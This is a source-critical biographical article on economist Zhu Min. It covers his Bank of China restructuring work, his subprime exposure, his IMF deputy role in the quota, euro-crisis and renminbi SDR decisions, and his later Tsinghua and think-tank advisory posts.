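# Zhu Min: his career at the Bank of China, the People's Bank of China, the IMF and Tsinghua

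## How did Zhu Min become a senior banker and central banker in China?

Zhu Min (朱民), born in Shanghai in 1952, is a Chinese economist and former banker. He spent thirteen years at the Bank of China and about half a year as a deputy governor of the People's Bank of China. From 2011 to 2016 he was a deputy managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world's economies and lends to countries that cannot meet their foreign payments. He was the first Chinese national to hold that rank. Since 2016 he has worked from Beijing as a university and think-tank economist and government adviser.

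People often confuse Zhu's two Chinese employers. The People's Bank of China (PBOC) is the central bank and runs monetary policy. The Bank of China is a commercial bank that takes deposits and makes loans, and its shares have traded on stock exchanges since 2006. In its prospectus for that listing, the bank described itself as one of the "Big Four" state lenders, with Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, China Construction Bank and Agricultural Bank of China. In the early decades of the People's Republic, it was the state's specialised bank for foreign exchange and foreign trade. The bank says it became a general commercial bank, still wholly state-owned, in 1994. It also issues banknotes, but only in Hong Kong and Macau.

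### From a fish cannery to the World Bank

Zhu was about fourteen when the Cultural Revolution began in 1966. Sender (2024) reports in *The Internationalist Economist*, a profile for the IMF's magazine, that he spent most of the following decade working in a fish-canning factory in Shanghai. His brother fared worse, ending up in the countryside of Anhui, a poor inland province. Neither finished high school. When the universities reopened after ten years, both got into Fudan, one of the best in the country. Zhu graduated in economics in 1982, at about thirty.

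He rarely talks about those years. Helen Qiao, an economist at Bank of America, described him to Sender as *yuan hua*, by which she meant a pebble worn smooth by a stream. The profile is warm and appeared in the magazine of an institution Zhu had helped run, which makes its character sketches somewhat less reliable.

The Chinese text of the Fudan Development Institute's *Min ZHU* (2016) gives the fullest set of dates. Zhu taught economics at Fudan from 1982 to 1985 and then left for the United States. By 1990 he had a master's in public administration from Princeton and a master's and a doctorate in economics from Johns Hopkins, where he stayed on as a policy researcher until 1991.

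By then he had also started at the World Bank in Washington, which lends to poorer countries for their development. He worked there from 1990 to 1996, but biographies differ on his role. The Shanghai Forum's *Zhu Min*, another Fudan biography, calls him a "consultant", while the IMF's *朱民* (2015), a biography in Japanese, calls him an "economist", as does Sender. The Chinese text from the Fudan Development Institute uses both terms, listing him as an "economist (consultant)" in the bank's policy department. Most likely he did an economist's work on a consultant's terms. In 1995 and 1996 he was also chief adviser on "China's Agenda 21", China's national plan for sustainable development, written after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio with support from the United Nations Development Programme. He told Sender that he went home to help rid China of the poverty he had known himself.

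Sources disagree on his year of birth. China Vitae, an online directory of Chinese officials, lists 1951, while Fudan and the IMF's magazine give 1952. The Bank of China's annual report for 2006 put his age at 54, which fits 1952 but not 1951.

### Thirteen years at the Bank of China

Zhu joined the Bank of China in 1996 as economic adviser to its president. He later ran the bank's research institute, which some English biographies call the "Institute of International Finance", though it had no connection with the Washington association of banks of the same name. He then headed the office that restructured and listed the bank's Hong Kong arm, and after that the office that did the same for the bank as a whole. He became assistant president in November 2003, and on 29 August 2006 the board approved his promotion to executive vice president.

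Zhu was assistant president and then vice president of the Bank of China itself, according to the Chinese text on the Fudan page and the bank's annual report. China Vitae and the English career list on the same Fudan page wrongly place him instead at its subsidiary, Bank of China (Hong Kong) Limited, from 2003 to 2009. He was also general manager of the subsidiary's board secretariat at the time, which may be how the mistake started.

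### How a bank full of bad loans went on sale

China's state banks had lent for years in line with government policy, and many of their borrowers could not repay. *Sharing China's Bank Restructuring Bill*, by the Bank for International Settlements economist Ma (2006), cites estimates that bad loans made up 40 to 50 percent of all lending at their peak in the late 1990s. The government had already tried twice to fix this, putting RMB 270 billion of new capital into the Big Four in 1998 and taking RMB 1.4 trillion of bad loans off their books at face value in 1999. Several years later the banks were still too weak to attract investors.

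The Bank of China first listed its main Hong Kong business, which was healthier than the rest of the bank. It put the business under a holding company, which BOC Hong Kong's *2004 Annual Report* dates to September 2001, and sold shares in that company in 2002. This was the first of the two listings that Zhu's offices handled. According to FinanceAsia's *Will NPLs haunt Bank of China HK and a future US listing?*, the Hong Kong arm passed most of its bad loans to its parent, and complications in the transfer may have been one reason it dropped a planned American listing. The parent now held those loans, so its own listing would be harder.

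That job started at the end of 2003, when the State Council, China's cabinet, picked the Bank of China and China Construction Bank to test a new kind of reform. Each bank would become a shareholding company, take in outside investors and then list on a stock exchange. The Bank of China's own history quotes the premier, Wen Jiabao, as saying of the plan that "we cannot afford to fail".

In January 2004 the Bank of China (2004) announced that it had received US$22.5 billion in new capital. Its spokesman credited the Ministry of Finance, but Ma traces the money to the PBOC's foreign reserves. The law forbids the central bank to own commercial banks, so the state set up an investment company, Central Huijin, to receive the PBOC's money and buy the shares with it. When the Bank of China became a joint-stock company later that year, Huijin owned all of it.

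Under the reform's rules, the bank could not use the new money to cover past losses, so the Ministry of Finance, as the previous owner, wrote off its whole stake in the two pilot banks, about RMB 320 billion in total.

Also in 2004, the PBOC bought RMB 320 billion of doubtful loans from the two banks and a third, Bank of Communications, at half their face value. It then auctioned them to state-owned companies that specialise in collecting bad debts, for 30 to 40 cents on the dollar, and absorbed the loss. By the Bank of China's own figures, its share of bad loans fell from 16.29 percent at the start of 2004 to 5.46 percent at the end of June. The ratio fell so quickly because the loans were written off or sold rather than collected. For the end of the year, the Bank of China (2005) reported a ratio of 5.12 percent and capital equal to 10.04 percent of its risk-weighted assets.

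On 26 August 2004 the Bank of China became Bank of China Limited, with a shareholders' meeting, a board of directors and a board of supervisors. In its *Q&A for the Joint-stock Reform* (2004), the bank promised accounts that met international standards, fuller disclosure, tighter internal checks, and hiring and pay closer to market practice.

The bank received the money before these controls were in place. In April 2005, after RMB 290 million had gone missing from a sub-branch and one of its officials had disappeared, the bank's spokesman told China Daily (2005) that its internal controls and governance were "far from perfect". A year later, days before the listing, an Associated Press story in China Daily, *BOC $9.7B IPO lures investors* (2006), reported that a former chairman, Wang Xuebing, was serving twelve years for taking bribes. Liu Jinbao, who had run the Hong Kong business, had received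 a suspended death sentence for embezzlement. Neither report connects Zhu with any of this, but he had to sell the bank to investors despite these problems.

**Foreign shareholders.** In 2005 the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), the Singaporean state investor Temasek, the Swiss bank UBS and the Asian Development Bank agreed to pay US$5.22 billion for just under 17 percent of the Bank of China, by Ma's count. The bank wanted expertise as well as cash. When the RBS deal was signed, Xiao Gang, the Bank of China's chairman, used a bank statement to praise the "prudent management style" of RBS, which the British government had to rescue three years later. Fred Goodwin, the chief executive of RBS, joined the Bank of China's board after the deal.

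The managers began their tour of investors on 11 May 2006, and the bank's shares started trading in Hong Kong on 1 June. The Bank of China puts the proceeds at HK$75.4 billion, about US$9.7 billion, and says that nearly a million people in Hong Kong, or one adult in six, applied for shares. On 5 July it also listed in Shanghai, selling 6.49 billion shares at RMB 3.08 each, for about RMB 20 billion in total.

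Zhu ran the office that prepared the bank for sale, which was a big job. But the State Council had chosen the bank and approved the plan, the PBOC and the Ministry of Finance had borne the losses, and Xiao Gang and the president, Li Lihui, were in charge of the bank. The magazine Asiamoney, in GlobalCapital's *CHINA*, therefore seems generous in introducing an interview with Zhu by calling him "the key individual responsible" for the restructuring.

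Zhu saw the demand for shares as a verdict on the bank. "The market votes with its money," he said in GlobalCapital's *Banking achievement*. But Ma estimates that the finance ministry and the central bank together bore about 85 percent of the cost of repairing China's banks. That makes the demand look less impressive, because investors were buying shares in a bank that taxpayers had already paid to clean up.

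### The warning of January 2007, and the bank's own mortgage bonds

*Min Zhu* (2012), an IMF biography from the San Francisco Fed, lists Zhu's duties as the bank's group executive vice president as finance and treasury, risk management, internal control, legal and compliance, and strategy and research. The bank's 2006 annual report puts his pay at RMB 1.19 million. Lonnie Dounn, the chief credit officer, made RMB 7.9 million that year and left in September.

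Zhu's reputation abroad began with a warning he gave in this job, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in late January 2007. Interest rates had been rising for two years, but borrowing was still cheap and investors were asking for very little extra return on risky debt. "Over liquidity is killing us," Zhu said, according to the Reuters report *Cheap money threatens to wash away global growth* (Waki and Dawson, 2007). By liquidity he meant money waiting to be invested. Asia Times' *Davos pointless pontificators* (2007) quotes him going further about the new securities that let banks pass their credit risk to others: "I'm really concerned because the money has to go somewhere." The columnist dismissed Zhu's remarks as platitudes and blamed China's own currency policy for much of the excess money.

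A more famous version of the warning is less well sourced. An Inter Press Service story from July 2011, when Zhu got his IMF post, credited him with warning about American subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit) "as early as 2007". The story, which survives as Global Issues' *China Advances a Grip on IMF*, quotes a speech in which he said "There is money everywhere" and that people were buying assets with "no idea of the risks they are taking". It gives no place or exact date for the speech, and it puts Zhu at the central bank, which he did not join until October 2009. Both Reuters and Dawn's *World must remain alert on inflation* identified him at Davos as group executive vice president of the Bank of China. The quotes are close enough to what he said at Davos that they may well come from the same meeting. But in the reports from that week, he worries about cheap money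 and credit derivatives in general and does not mention subprime mortgages.

Others also voiced concern. Rediff's summary of that winter's worries listed Zhu alongside Jean-Claude Trichet, the president of the European Central Bank, and Malcolm Knight, the head of the Bank for International Settlements. Trichet told the Davos audience to prepare for a general repricing of risk, a warning at least as precise as anything Zhu said.

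In March 2007, five weeks after Davos, Zhu and Wen Bin, an analyst at the bank's research institute, forecast that world stock markets would reach new highs that year. They gave excess liquidity as a main reason and warned of the risks, according to China Daily's *Experts predict new high for global stock markets* (2007). The forecast is compatible with Zhu's position at Davos, since excess liquidity can push prices up for a good while before it does any harm, but someone who followed the forecast would have bought shares.

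The Bank of China had itself bought some of the riskiest assets on the market. In March, Zhu had told China Daily (2007) that the bank would try to reduce its foreign-exchange exposure after losses in that business. In August, the bank and its Hong Kong subsidiary disclosed US$11.25 billion of holdings tied to American subprime loans, the largest exposure that any Asian company had reported. *Financial institutions in Asia feel subprime shock* (Simpkins, 2007) reports that the Bank of China's part included US$8.965 billion of mortgage bonds and US$682 million of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities that repackage other debts. Zhu had expressed worry about such products in Davos, and his duties included treasury and risk management, but this does not establish who at the bank decided to buy them, or when. The Chinese banks disclosed their exposure early, and Euromoney's *Chinese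 banks own up on sub-prime exposure* judged them more forthright than many of the investment banks that had sold their shares.

Zhu gave his own account in a later Euromoney interview, *Zhu Min, Bank of China*, which appears from its content to date from about 2009. He said Chinese banks had come through fairly well "not because we had better risk management" but because they had a "more vanilla business model", meaning they mostly just made loans. He put Bank of China's subprime assets at 2.37 percent of its investment portfolio when the crisis began. The interviewer mentioned losses of around US$1 billion and asked whether RBS and UBS, the foreign shareholders, had influenced the purchases. Zhu did not think so. He said the bank had spent the previous eighteen months completely rebuilding its system for managing market risk, with help from people RBS and UBS had sent.

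Zhu deserves more credit for this candour than for the Davos remark, since plenty of people were saying similar things. It also undercuts the story told about him in 2011. In January 2007 he saw that money was too cheap and that investors were taking risks they did not understand, but his own bank was one of those investors.

### A short stay at the central bank

In September 2009, while still at the Bank of China, Zhu told China Daily (2009) that the government's RMB 4 trillion stimulus in response to the crisis, which included railways, nuclear power stations and city utilities, would lay the ground for later growth. He worried that it might also cause bubbles in property, commodities and shares, and he saw a danger of falling prices in industry, where profits were shrinking.

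The next month he moved to the PBOC as a deputy governor and a member of its Communist Party committee. He took charge of international affairs, policy research and credit information, which covers the records lenders use to check on borrowers. His three American degrees, six years at the World Bank and time running a research institute suited him to the work. For the first time, he spoke on economic policy for the Chinese state rather than for a state-controlled company.

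He had little time to accomplish much there. His most visible appearance in the post was on a World Economic Forum panel with Barney Frank, the American congressman who chaired the House Financial Services Committee. They discussed what might set off the next global crisis. Institutional Investor's *A Frank Exchange* called the two an "odd couple". The panel almost certainly took place in January 2010, at the only Davos meeting during his term. On 24 February, IMF head Dominique Strauss-Kahn named Zhu his special adviser, and by early May Zhu was working in Washington.

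## What did he do at the International Monetary Fund?

Zhu spent a little over a year as Strauss-Kahn's special adviser and then five years in the IMF's top management under Christine Lagarde. China Economic Review's *PBoC deputy governor named special advisor to IMF head* called the adviser's job the highest-profile position that any Chinese national held at the IMF, but cited observers who expected Zhu to have no direct influence over policy. China Daily (2010) was more optimistic and saw a boost to China's "lead role in reshaping the global financial order". According to Chinese media reports cited in DW's *Managing funds* (2011), Beijing had moved him to the central bank in 2009 partly to put him on the path to the IMF. That would explain why he stayed at the central bank so briefly.

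### A fourth deputy

Strauss-Kahn resigned in 2011, and many people in China wanted Zhu to run for his job. The Chinese government instead backed Lagarde, then France's finance minister, over Agustín Carstens, the head of Mexico's central bank. Lagarde had promised emerging economies more say. Once elected, she added a fourth deputy post, and on 12 July she proposed Zhu for it. He took office on 26 July.

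China's foreign ministry welcomed the appointment as "major progress" in the representation of emerging economies. In The Wall Street Journal's *IMF Names US's Lipton To No. 2 Post* (2011), the former IMF economist Arvind Subramanian called Zhu "very good and articulate" but saw the appointment as part of a trade: "It must be quid pro quo. How can it not be?" According to the Inter Press Service story on Global Issues, Beijing hoped Zhu would help change "West-centric" thinking at the IMF.

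In the same announcement, Lagarde kept an American in the second-ranking job by naming David Lipton, a White House economic aide, as first deputy managing director. By a decades-old convention, a European runs the IMF and Washington picks the number two. Washington had also supported Lagarde. Creating a new post let her give China a place without taking one from anybody else. MercoPress' *China secures one of IMF four Deputy Managing Director posts* (2011) lists the other two deputies as Naoyuki Shinohara of Japan and Nemat Shafik, a national of Egypt, Britain and the United States.

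### What a deputy can decide

Each IMF member country has a governor, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank. The governors decide the biggest questions, such as the size of each country's quota. They leave regular business, including loans, to an Executive Board of 24 directors, each representing one country or a group of countries. The managing director chairs the Board and appoints the deputies with the Board's approval.

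A deputy oversees the work of the staff and chairs the Board when the managing director is absent. *How Independent Evaluation Strengthens IMF Governance*, a chapter by Collyns and Kim for the IMF's evaluation office, says that the Board works largely from papers prepared by management and staff, and that many directors feel management has more influence than they do. Zhu could therefore affect what reached the Board and what the staff recommended, but he could not approve a loan, change a quota or admit a currency to the SDR basket.

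This matters because Sender, in her profile, credits him with a part in several decisions that belonged to other people.

### The quota reform

Sender writes that Zhu, "in his first year", helped bring about a 6 percent shift in quota shares to emerging and developing economies. A country's quota determines most of its voting power at the IMF and how much money it must commit, and it affects how much the country can borrow.

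The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, committed to further reform of the IMF in September 2009, when Zhu still worked at the Bank of China. The Executive Board approved the reform package on 5 November 2010. According to the IMF (2010), governors with 95.32 percent of the votes had backed it by 15 December, more than the 85 percent required. Zhu was then a special adviser, not yet part of management.

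The 6 percent figure is also a bit misleading. It refers to "dynamic" emerging and developing countries, roughly those whose economies had outgrown their quotas, and some of their gain came from other developing countries. In the tables the IMF (2010) published with the package, the share of all emerging and developing countries rises only from 39.5 to 42.3 percent.

The reform took another five years to take effect. It required an amendment to the IMF's founding treaty, which three fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the votes, had to accept. The United States held about 16.7 percent and could block it alone. Congress passed the necessary law only in December 2015. According to the IMF's *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective* (2016), the amendment took effect on 26 January 2016, six months before Zhu left. China's quota share was due to rise from 3.996 to 6.394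 percent, the third largest, according to PBOC figures in *China Welcomes U.S. Ratification of Imf Quota Reforms*.

Zhu may well have helped win support for the reform in 2010, since Strauss-Kahn had hired him to explain emerging economies to the IMF. But the reform was under way before he arrived, and he had no authority over the votes that passed it.

### China's money in the euro crisis

Sender writes that Zhu was "instrumental in persuading China to contribute $45 billion" when the IMF needed more money during the euro area's debt crisis. She quotes Siddharth Tiwari, who then worked in the IMF's strategy department, recalling it as "by far the largest contribution".

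China pledged $43 billion to the IMF in June 2012, at the G20 summit in Los Cabos, Mexico, according to Reuters' *China rounds off push for bigger IMF war chest* (2012) and the Bretton Woods Project (2012), a group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank. The pledge was not $45 billion, nor was it the largest. In April the IMF (2012) had listed pledges of about $200 billion from the euro area and $60 billion from Japan, and thanked China without giving an amount. Germany probably lent more than China too. When members renewed their loans under a later agreement, the IMF's *The International Monetary Fund Successfully Completes the Extension of Access* (2018) listed €41.5 billion from the Bundesbank, worth more than China's $43 billion at the exchange rate of the time.

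Tiwari's recollection is more accurate if he meant emerging economies. Brazil, Russia and India pledged $10 billion each, South Africa $2 billion and Saudi Arabia $15 billion.

China's "contribution" was a promised loan. The money formed part of a $456 billion reserve from 37 countries, which any member in trouble could use, including those outside Europe. The IMF would draw on it only after using up much of its other funds, and would repay it with interest (IMF, 2012).

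Tiwari was there, so his view that few Chinese officials had the "heft" to win Beijing over deserves some weight. But China had lent to the IMF before without Zhu's help. In September 2009, a month before Zhu joined the PBOC, the bank agreed to buy up to about $50 billion of IMF notes, the first such deal in the IMF's history (IMF, 2009).

### How the renminbi entered the SDR basket

The IMF created the special drawing right (SDR) in 1969 as an extra reserve asset for its members. A government that holds SDRs can exchange them with other members for currencies such as dollars or euros. The IMF calculates the SDR's value by adding up fixed amounts of several major currencies at the day's exchange rates, so a currency that strengthens makes up a larger part of the total.

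To join the basket, a currency must come from one of the world's largest exporters, and the IMF must judge it "freely usable", meaning that it is in fact widely used for international payments and widely traded in the main currency markets. In 2010 China met the export condition, but the IMF did not judge the renminbi freely usable.

A currency can count as "freely usable" even if its country has capital controls. The IMF's *Q and A on 2015 SDR Review* (2015) points out that the pound and the yen qualified while Britain and Japan still restricted some movements of capital. The IMF had no numerical threshold, so the Board had to use its judgement. By 2015 the renminbi's use abroad had grown considerably, and China had opened its domestic bond and currency markets to foreign central banks. The staff recommended admitting the renminbi to the SDR basket, and the Board agreed on 30 November 2015.

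The Board also changed the formula for the weights. As the IMF (2015) describes it, half of a currency's weight now comes from exports and half from finance, with three financial measures counting equally:

weight = 1/2 exports + 1/6 official reserves held in the currency + 1/6 currency trading + 1/6 international bank liabilities and debt securities

The resulting shares of the basket were 41.73 percent for the dollar, 30.93 for the euro, 10.92 for the renminbi, 8.33 for the yen and 8.09 for the pound. The new basket took effect on 1 October 2016, after Zhu had left the IMF.

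Sender writes that Zhu "pushed for" the renminbi's inclusion, but she gives no details of what he did. This is still the most believable of her claims about him, because he was by then a deputy managing director and the staff's recommendation mattered a great deal in a decision without a fixed threshold. The staff would have struggled to write that recommendation if the Chinese authorities had not opened those markets first.

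### Jobs, inequality and small islands

Zhu told Sender that the IMF used to focus too narrowly on trade balances, budgets and exchange rates, and that it should give more weight to jobs and growth in developing countries and to income inequality. He said it took him two and a half years to win over the Board.

Zhu certainly campaigned for the IMF to focus on jobs. The IMF's list of his blog posts includes *Jobs and Growth: Can't Have One Without the Other?* from April 2012 and *Restoring Jobs by Restoring Growth* from October 2012. But by June 2012, less than a year after he became a deputy managing director, the IMF was already urging governments to create more jobs and reduce unemployment in Europe. High unemployment after the financial crisis would have pushed the IMF in this direction anyway. Zhu may have been talking about a later, more formal decision by the Board, but he gave no date.

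The claim about small islands rests mostly on one unnamed former IMF official, who told Sender that Zhu "was the one who worked to give small island member states a voice". Zhu also published a post on small states in April 2013. These countries have few votes and usually share a director with much larger ones. Collyns and Kim report that a working group of the Executive Board has been particularly effective in representing them. That group is part of the board, not of management, where Zhu worked. He was probably a useful ally of the islands, but not their only one.

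### Spillovers and house prices

Zhu often spoke about the ties between economies. At the London School of Economics, he argued that countries were forming economic "clusters" that depended less on geography than before, and that advanced economies increasingly went through the same policy cycle. Before the financial crisis, he said, Europe had been more loosely connected, with one hub around Britain and another around France and Italy. Central Banking's *IMF's Zhu examines impact of changing global relationships on Asian economies* reports that he advised Asian governments to build "good macroeconomic foundations" against the "tremendous spillovers" from elsewhere. In March 2013, he told about 50 people at Brown University that growing interdependence had completely restructured the world economy, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *IMF official addresses impact of globalization* (2013).

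His most quoted speech, given in June 2014 at a conference the IMF held with Germany's central bank, was about house prices. He had earlier been in charge of risk management at the Bank of China, which owned billions of dollars of American mortgage bonds. Zhu (2014) said in *Housing Markets, Financial Stability and the Economy* that more than two thirds of the nearly 50 systemic banking crises in recent decades had followed a boom and bust in house prices. In Ireland, bailing out the banks had cost the government 40 percent of a year's national output.

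He thought the property booms to worry about were those financed by borrowing. Of 23 countries that had booms in both property and credit before the global crisis, 21 suffered a financial crisis or a severe drop in growth. Seven other countries had a property boom without a credit boom, and only two of them had a systemic crisis.

The argument is sensible, but the numbers make it look stronger than it is. Zhu counted severe drops in growth as bad outcomes for the first group but counted only systemic crises for the second, adding that the recessions were "relatively mild" on average. Seven is also a small number, and all thirty countries went through the same global crisis.

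Zhu called spotting an overpriced housing market "more of an art than a science". Comparing house prices with rents and incomes is a start, but both ratios were high in Belgium and the IMF still saw little risk of a crash there. He also saw limits to the remedies. Capping mortgages relative to the home's value or the borrower's income seemed to cool prices and lending in the short run, but it did not affect foreigners who paid cash, whose purchases Hong Kong and Singapore had taxed. Making banks hold more capital against mortgages had mixed effects on lending, partly because banks often have spare capital during a boom.

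He said higher interest rates could also help, but many countries needed low rates for their recovery. This complicated his main message, that "the era of 'benign neglect' of house price booms is over", because countries often could not use the most powerful tool. Ahir (2016) was still quoting the phrase at the IMF, in *Global House Prices*, after Zhu had left.

### His case for changing the IMF

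Zhu has continued to argue for reform since then, telling Sender in 2024 that the IMF "needs to reposition itself". Sender doubts that it can, because many of his ideas go well beyond the IMF's present role and the United States remains its dominant member.

Zhu thinks voting rights at the IMF are "way behind" the world economy, about half of which is now in emerging markets, by Sender's figure. Collyns and Kim find that the 2010 reform brought quotas much closer to economic size measured at market exchange rates. But emerging and developing countries remain well short of their share if the measure adjusts for their lower prices, as China would prefer. The larger obstacle is the 85 percent of votes needed to change quotas. The United States has about 16.5 percent, just enough to block a change, and has little reason to accept one that would take it below 15 percent. The review of quotas that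 ended in February 2020 produced no increase.

Zhu is uneasy about the world's reliance on the dollar and wants the IMF's Special Drawing Rights (SDRs) to be easier to trade. SDRs are now a claim that governments exchange among themselves, so letting investors trade them would be a big change. The United States could veto that change if it required amending the IMF's treaty, and the US government has little obvious reason to help build a rival to the dollar.

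Zhu wants the IMF to raise the alarm when a crisis is just beginning. This is well within its mandate, and the IMF already runs an "Early Warning Exercise" with the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and finance ministries. The Independent Evaluation Office's *Recurring Issues from a decade of evaluation* (2014) mentions the exercise. But a crisis is hard to recognize at that stage. The IMF failed to anticipate how fragile the financial system had become before 2008, and Collyns and Kim list groupthink among its weaknesses. Zhu's proposal, as Sender reports it, does not explain how a new system would avoid the same mistake.

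Zhu would also like the IMF to help groups of countries set up regional funds to support one another. Sender's example is the Chiang Mai Initiative, under which Southeast Asian countries, China, Japan and South Korea agreed to lend each other currency after the Asian crisis of the late 1990s, partly to become less dependent on the IMF. Zhu is asking the IMF and its largest shareholder to support arrangements that could reduce their influence. However, the IMF may already have little influence in the region, because very few Asian emerging economies have borrowed from it since that crisis.

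On climate, Zhu wants the IMF to coordinate fiscal policy across countries. "The World Bank can do projects," he said. "But who can support global fiscal policy for financing the transition? Nobody is there." The objection about the IMF's mandate is strongest here, since its central job is to deal with payments crises. Sender also questions whether any international organisation could do what Zhu asks. Zhu is right that nobody is doing this job, but that is a weak argument for giving it to the IMF in particular.

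### Tao Zhang takes over

Zhu stepped down on 25 July 2016, at the end of his five-year term. In Washington he had started a book club and spent weekends repairing houses in poor neighbourhoods. Before he left, he gave presents to everyone, including the electrician who changed his light bulbs.

On 8 July Lagarde had proposed Tao Zhang to succeed Zhu from 22 August. Zhang was a deputy governor of the PBOC, as Zhu had been, but he knew the IMF better than Zhu had on arrival. He had been China's executive director there from 2011 to 2015 (IMF 2016), so he, rather than Zhu, had represented China on the Board for most of Zhu's term. Lipton was still first deputy, and another deputy, Mitsuhiro Furusawa, was Japanese (Lawder 2016, for Reuters). Zhang's appointment kept China in the informal division of the posts by nationality, which it had joined in 2011. Collyns and Kim later criticised this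 division as a threat to selection on merit.

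## What posts has he held since returning to China in 2016?

Since leaving Washington, Zhu has run one organisation, Tsinghua University's National Institute of Financial Research (NIFR), which he headed from 2017 to 2022. He has also held a senior title at a state-backed think tank and sat on several government advisory committees and the boards of the World Economic Forum and the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank. His published biographies don't list salaries, but heading NIFR was very likely a paid job, while committee and board members usually earn their living elsewhere. None of these posts gave him the power to decide government policy. He was last close to that power at the PBOC.

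### The institute at Tsinghua

NIFR opened in March 2014 and is part of Tsinghua's PBC School of Finance. Tsinghua founded it with the research arms of the PBOC and of the banking, securities and insurance regulators, according to the school's 2026 brochure. The school itself began in 1981 as the PBOC's own graduate school and joined Tsinghua in 2012. Chinese bankers call the school Wudaokou, after its neighbourhood in Beijing, and sometimes "the Whampoa of finance", after the academy that trained many of China's generals in the 1920s.

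In January 2017, Tsinghua PBCSF's *ZHU Min Is Announced the Head of NIFR* (2017) announced that the university and the PBOC, Zhu's former employer, had both approved him as head of the institute. It then had fourteen research centres and a financial technology lab. Boao Forum for Asia's *LI Jiange* (2017) lists Li as co-head, so Zhu shared the post at least at first. Li was also vice chairman of Central Huijin, the state company that had bought the Bank of China's shares in 2004.

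Ma Jun, the PBOC's former chief economist, took over a research centre at the same school in 2017, according to Caixin's *Former Central Bank Chief Economist to Head Research Center at Tsinghua* (2017).

NIFR produces policy research on financial reform, regulation and stability, mainly for the bodies that founded it. Much of this kind of advice is never made public, so it is hard to judge an institute like NIFR from its publications. By the school's count, its researchers sent 109 confidential reports to central government and other high-level bodies in 2025, and officials adopted or wrote comments on 26 of them. Those figures cover the whole school and date from after Zhu's time as head, so they don't measure his own work.

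Zhu's plans for the institute are better documented than his results. He wanted it to study questions "on the state level and with the global vision", to draw on Tsinghua's strength in technology, and to exchange visits with financial institutes abroad. That December Tsinghua opened a separate institute for financial technology at the same school. This fits what Zhu wanted, but the brochure does not connect him with it. NIFR and the school also run an annual academic conference on Chinese finance, another format he had in mind.

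### Is he still its head?

On 10 July 2026 Zhu gave a lecture at the PBOC on changes in the international monetary system, how to measure a currency's international use, and digital currencies. Pan Gongsheng, the PBOC's governor, chaired it. TMTPost, a Chinese business news outlet, called Zhu the *yuanzhang* of NIFR in its report on the lecture, which it credited to the PBOC's website.

Translators have translated *yuanzhang* as "dean", "head", "president" and "chairman". Boao Forum for Asia's *Dr. Min ZHU* (2017) uses "President", while the forum's 2019 biography uses "Chairman". These titles all refer to the same job, so only its dates are unclear.

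Tsinghua PBCSF (2024) lists his chairmanship as a past post, held from 2017 to 2022, and the World Economic Forum also lists it as past. When Zhu chaired a seminar at Tsinghua on 9 June 2026, a month before the lecture, Tsinghua PBCSF's write-up, *GEG50 Closed-Door Seminar* (2026), gave only his former titles at the IMF and the PBOC. When he spoke at another Tsinghua forum in September, the financial news site JRJ introduced him only as a former deputy head of the IMF. The school's brochure, printed in April, names no head of NIFR and does not include Zhu among the school's leaders or full-time teachers.

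An outdated title carried over from old records seems more likely than a reappointment by Tsinghua in the weeks between the seminar and the lecture. But the PBOC helped found the institute and approved his first appointment, so it would probably know who runs it, and the available evidence does not settle the question.

He still works with the school. The June seminar was the first in "Advancing a Strong RMB", a series Zhu started and chairs for the Global Economic Governance 50 Forum, a policy group that the school hosts.

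### The "super think tank"

The China Center for International Economic Exchanges (CCIEE) opened in Beijing in March 2009, when China's leaders wanted advice on the global financial crisis. Hou (2009), in *Top level think tank set up for policymaking*, reports that Premier Wen Jiabao ordered its creation and that it combined two centres belonging to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's economic planning agency. Zeng Peiyan, a former vice premier, became chairman.

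People soon called it the "super think tank". According to Brookings' *China's New Think Tanks*, the State Council approved its founding, and its charter placed it under the NDRC's "guidance and supervision". Its office was a few hundred metres from Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound. Four months after opening, it held a conference for about 900 people, where Executive Vice Premier Li Keqiang gave the keynote speech and Wen met the guests.

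Some of this would probably embarrass an American think tank, but Chinese think tanks often seek close ties with the government and especially value access to top leaders, according to Brookings. CCIEE seems to have had some freedom in how it raised money. According to the AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *China Moves Powerful Think Tank Under State Academy Amid Reform Push* (2026), its income included government contracts, membership fees, sponsorship and consulting for local governments, and it could send recommendations directly to national leaders.

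Zhu was a vice chairman of CCIEE by January 2021, according to a biography on the Chinese portal Sina. The title was probably less grand than it sounds, since CCIEE had several vice chairmen from the start, drawn from government, business and universities. He still held the post in mid-2024, according to Tsinghua PBCSF and Sender. By 2026 the World Economic Forum listed him instead as a member of CCIEE's Senior Expert Advisory Committee.

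In between, in January 2026, the centre moved from the NDRC to the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a large research body directly under the State Council. Officials presented the transfer as part of a wider overhaul of think tanks, and Caixin's digest reports that people from the academy took over the top Communist Party posts at the centre. Zhu may have lost the vice chairmanship as part of these changes, but the exact date of his change of title is unknown and could have been a year before the transfer.

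Zhu went from a leadership title to a purely advisory one at a centre that now reports to an academy instead of the planning agency.

### Committees and boards

Few of Zhu's biographies give the dates he took up his other seats, so the years below are those in which a biography listed him as holding them. He may have joined earlier. The years come mainly from Sina's 2021 biography, the 2024 Tsinghua page and the World Economic Forum's 2026 biography.

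| Body | Role of the body | Years listed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert committee for the 14th Five-Year Plan | Advice on the national plan for 2021–2025 | 2021, 2024 |
| Expert committee for the 15th Five-Year Plan | Advice on the national plan for 2026–2030 | 2026 |
| Foreign Policy Advisory Committee | Advice to the foreign ministry | 2021, 2024, 2026 |
| Expert Advisory Committee of the State Internet Information Office | Advice to the internet regulator | 2021, 2024, 2026 |
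| Chief Executive's Advisory Council, Hong Kong | Advice to the head of Hong Kong's government | 2026 |
| World Economic Forum, board of trustees | Oversight of the organisation behind the Davos meetings | 2016, 2019, 2021, 2024, 2026 |
| Peterson Institute, board | Oversight of the institute | 2019, 2021, 2024, 2026 |

The internet committee belongs to the State Internet Information Office, now better known in English as the Cyberspace Administration of China. The agency regulates online content, data and AI services, and companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have to file their models with it. The Chinese text of the 2021 biography instead names the Communist Party's central cyberspace office, but the two are essentially one organisation with a state name and a Party name. Zhu advises the agency but does not write or enforce its rules.

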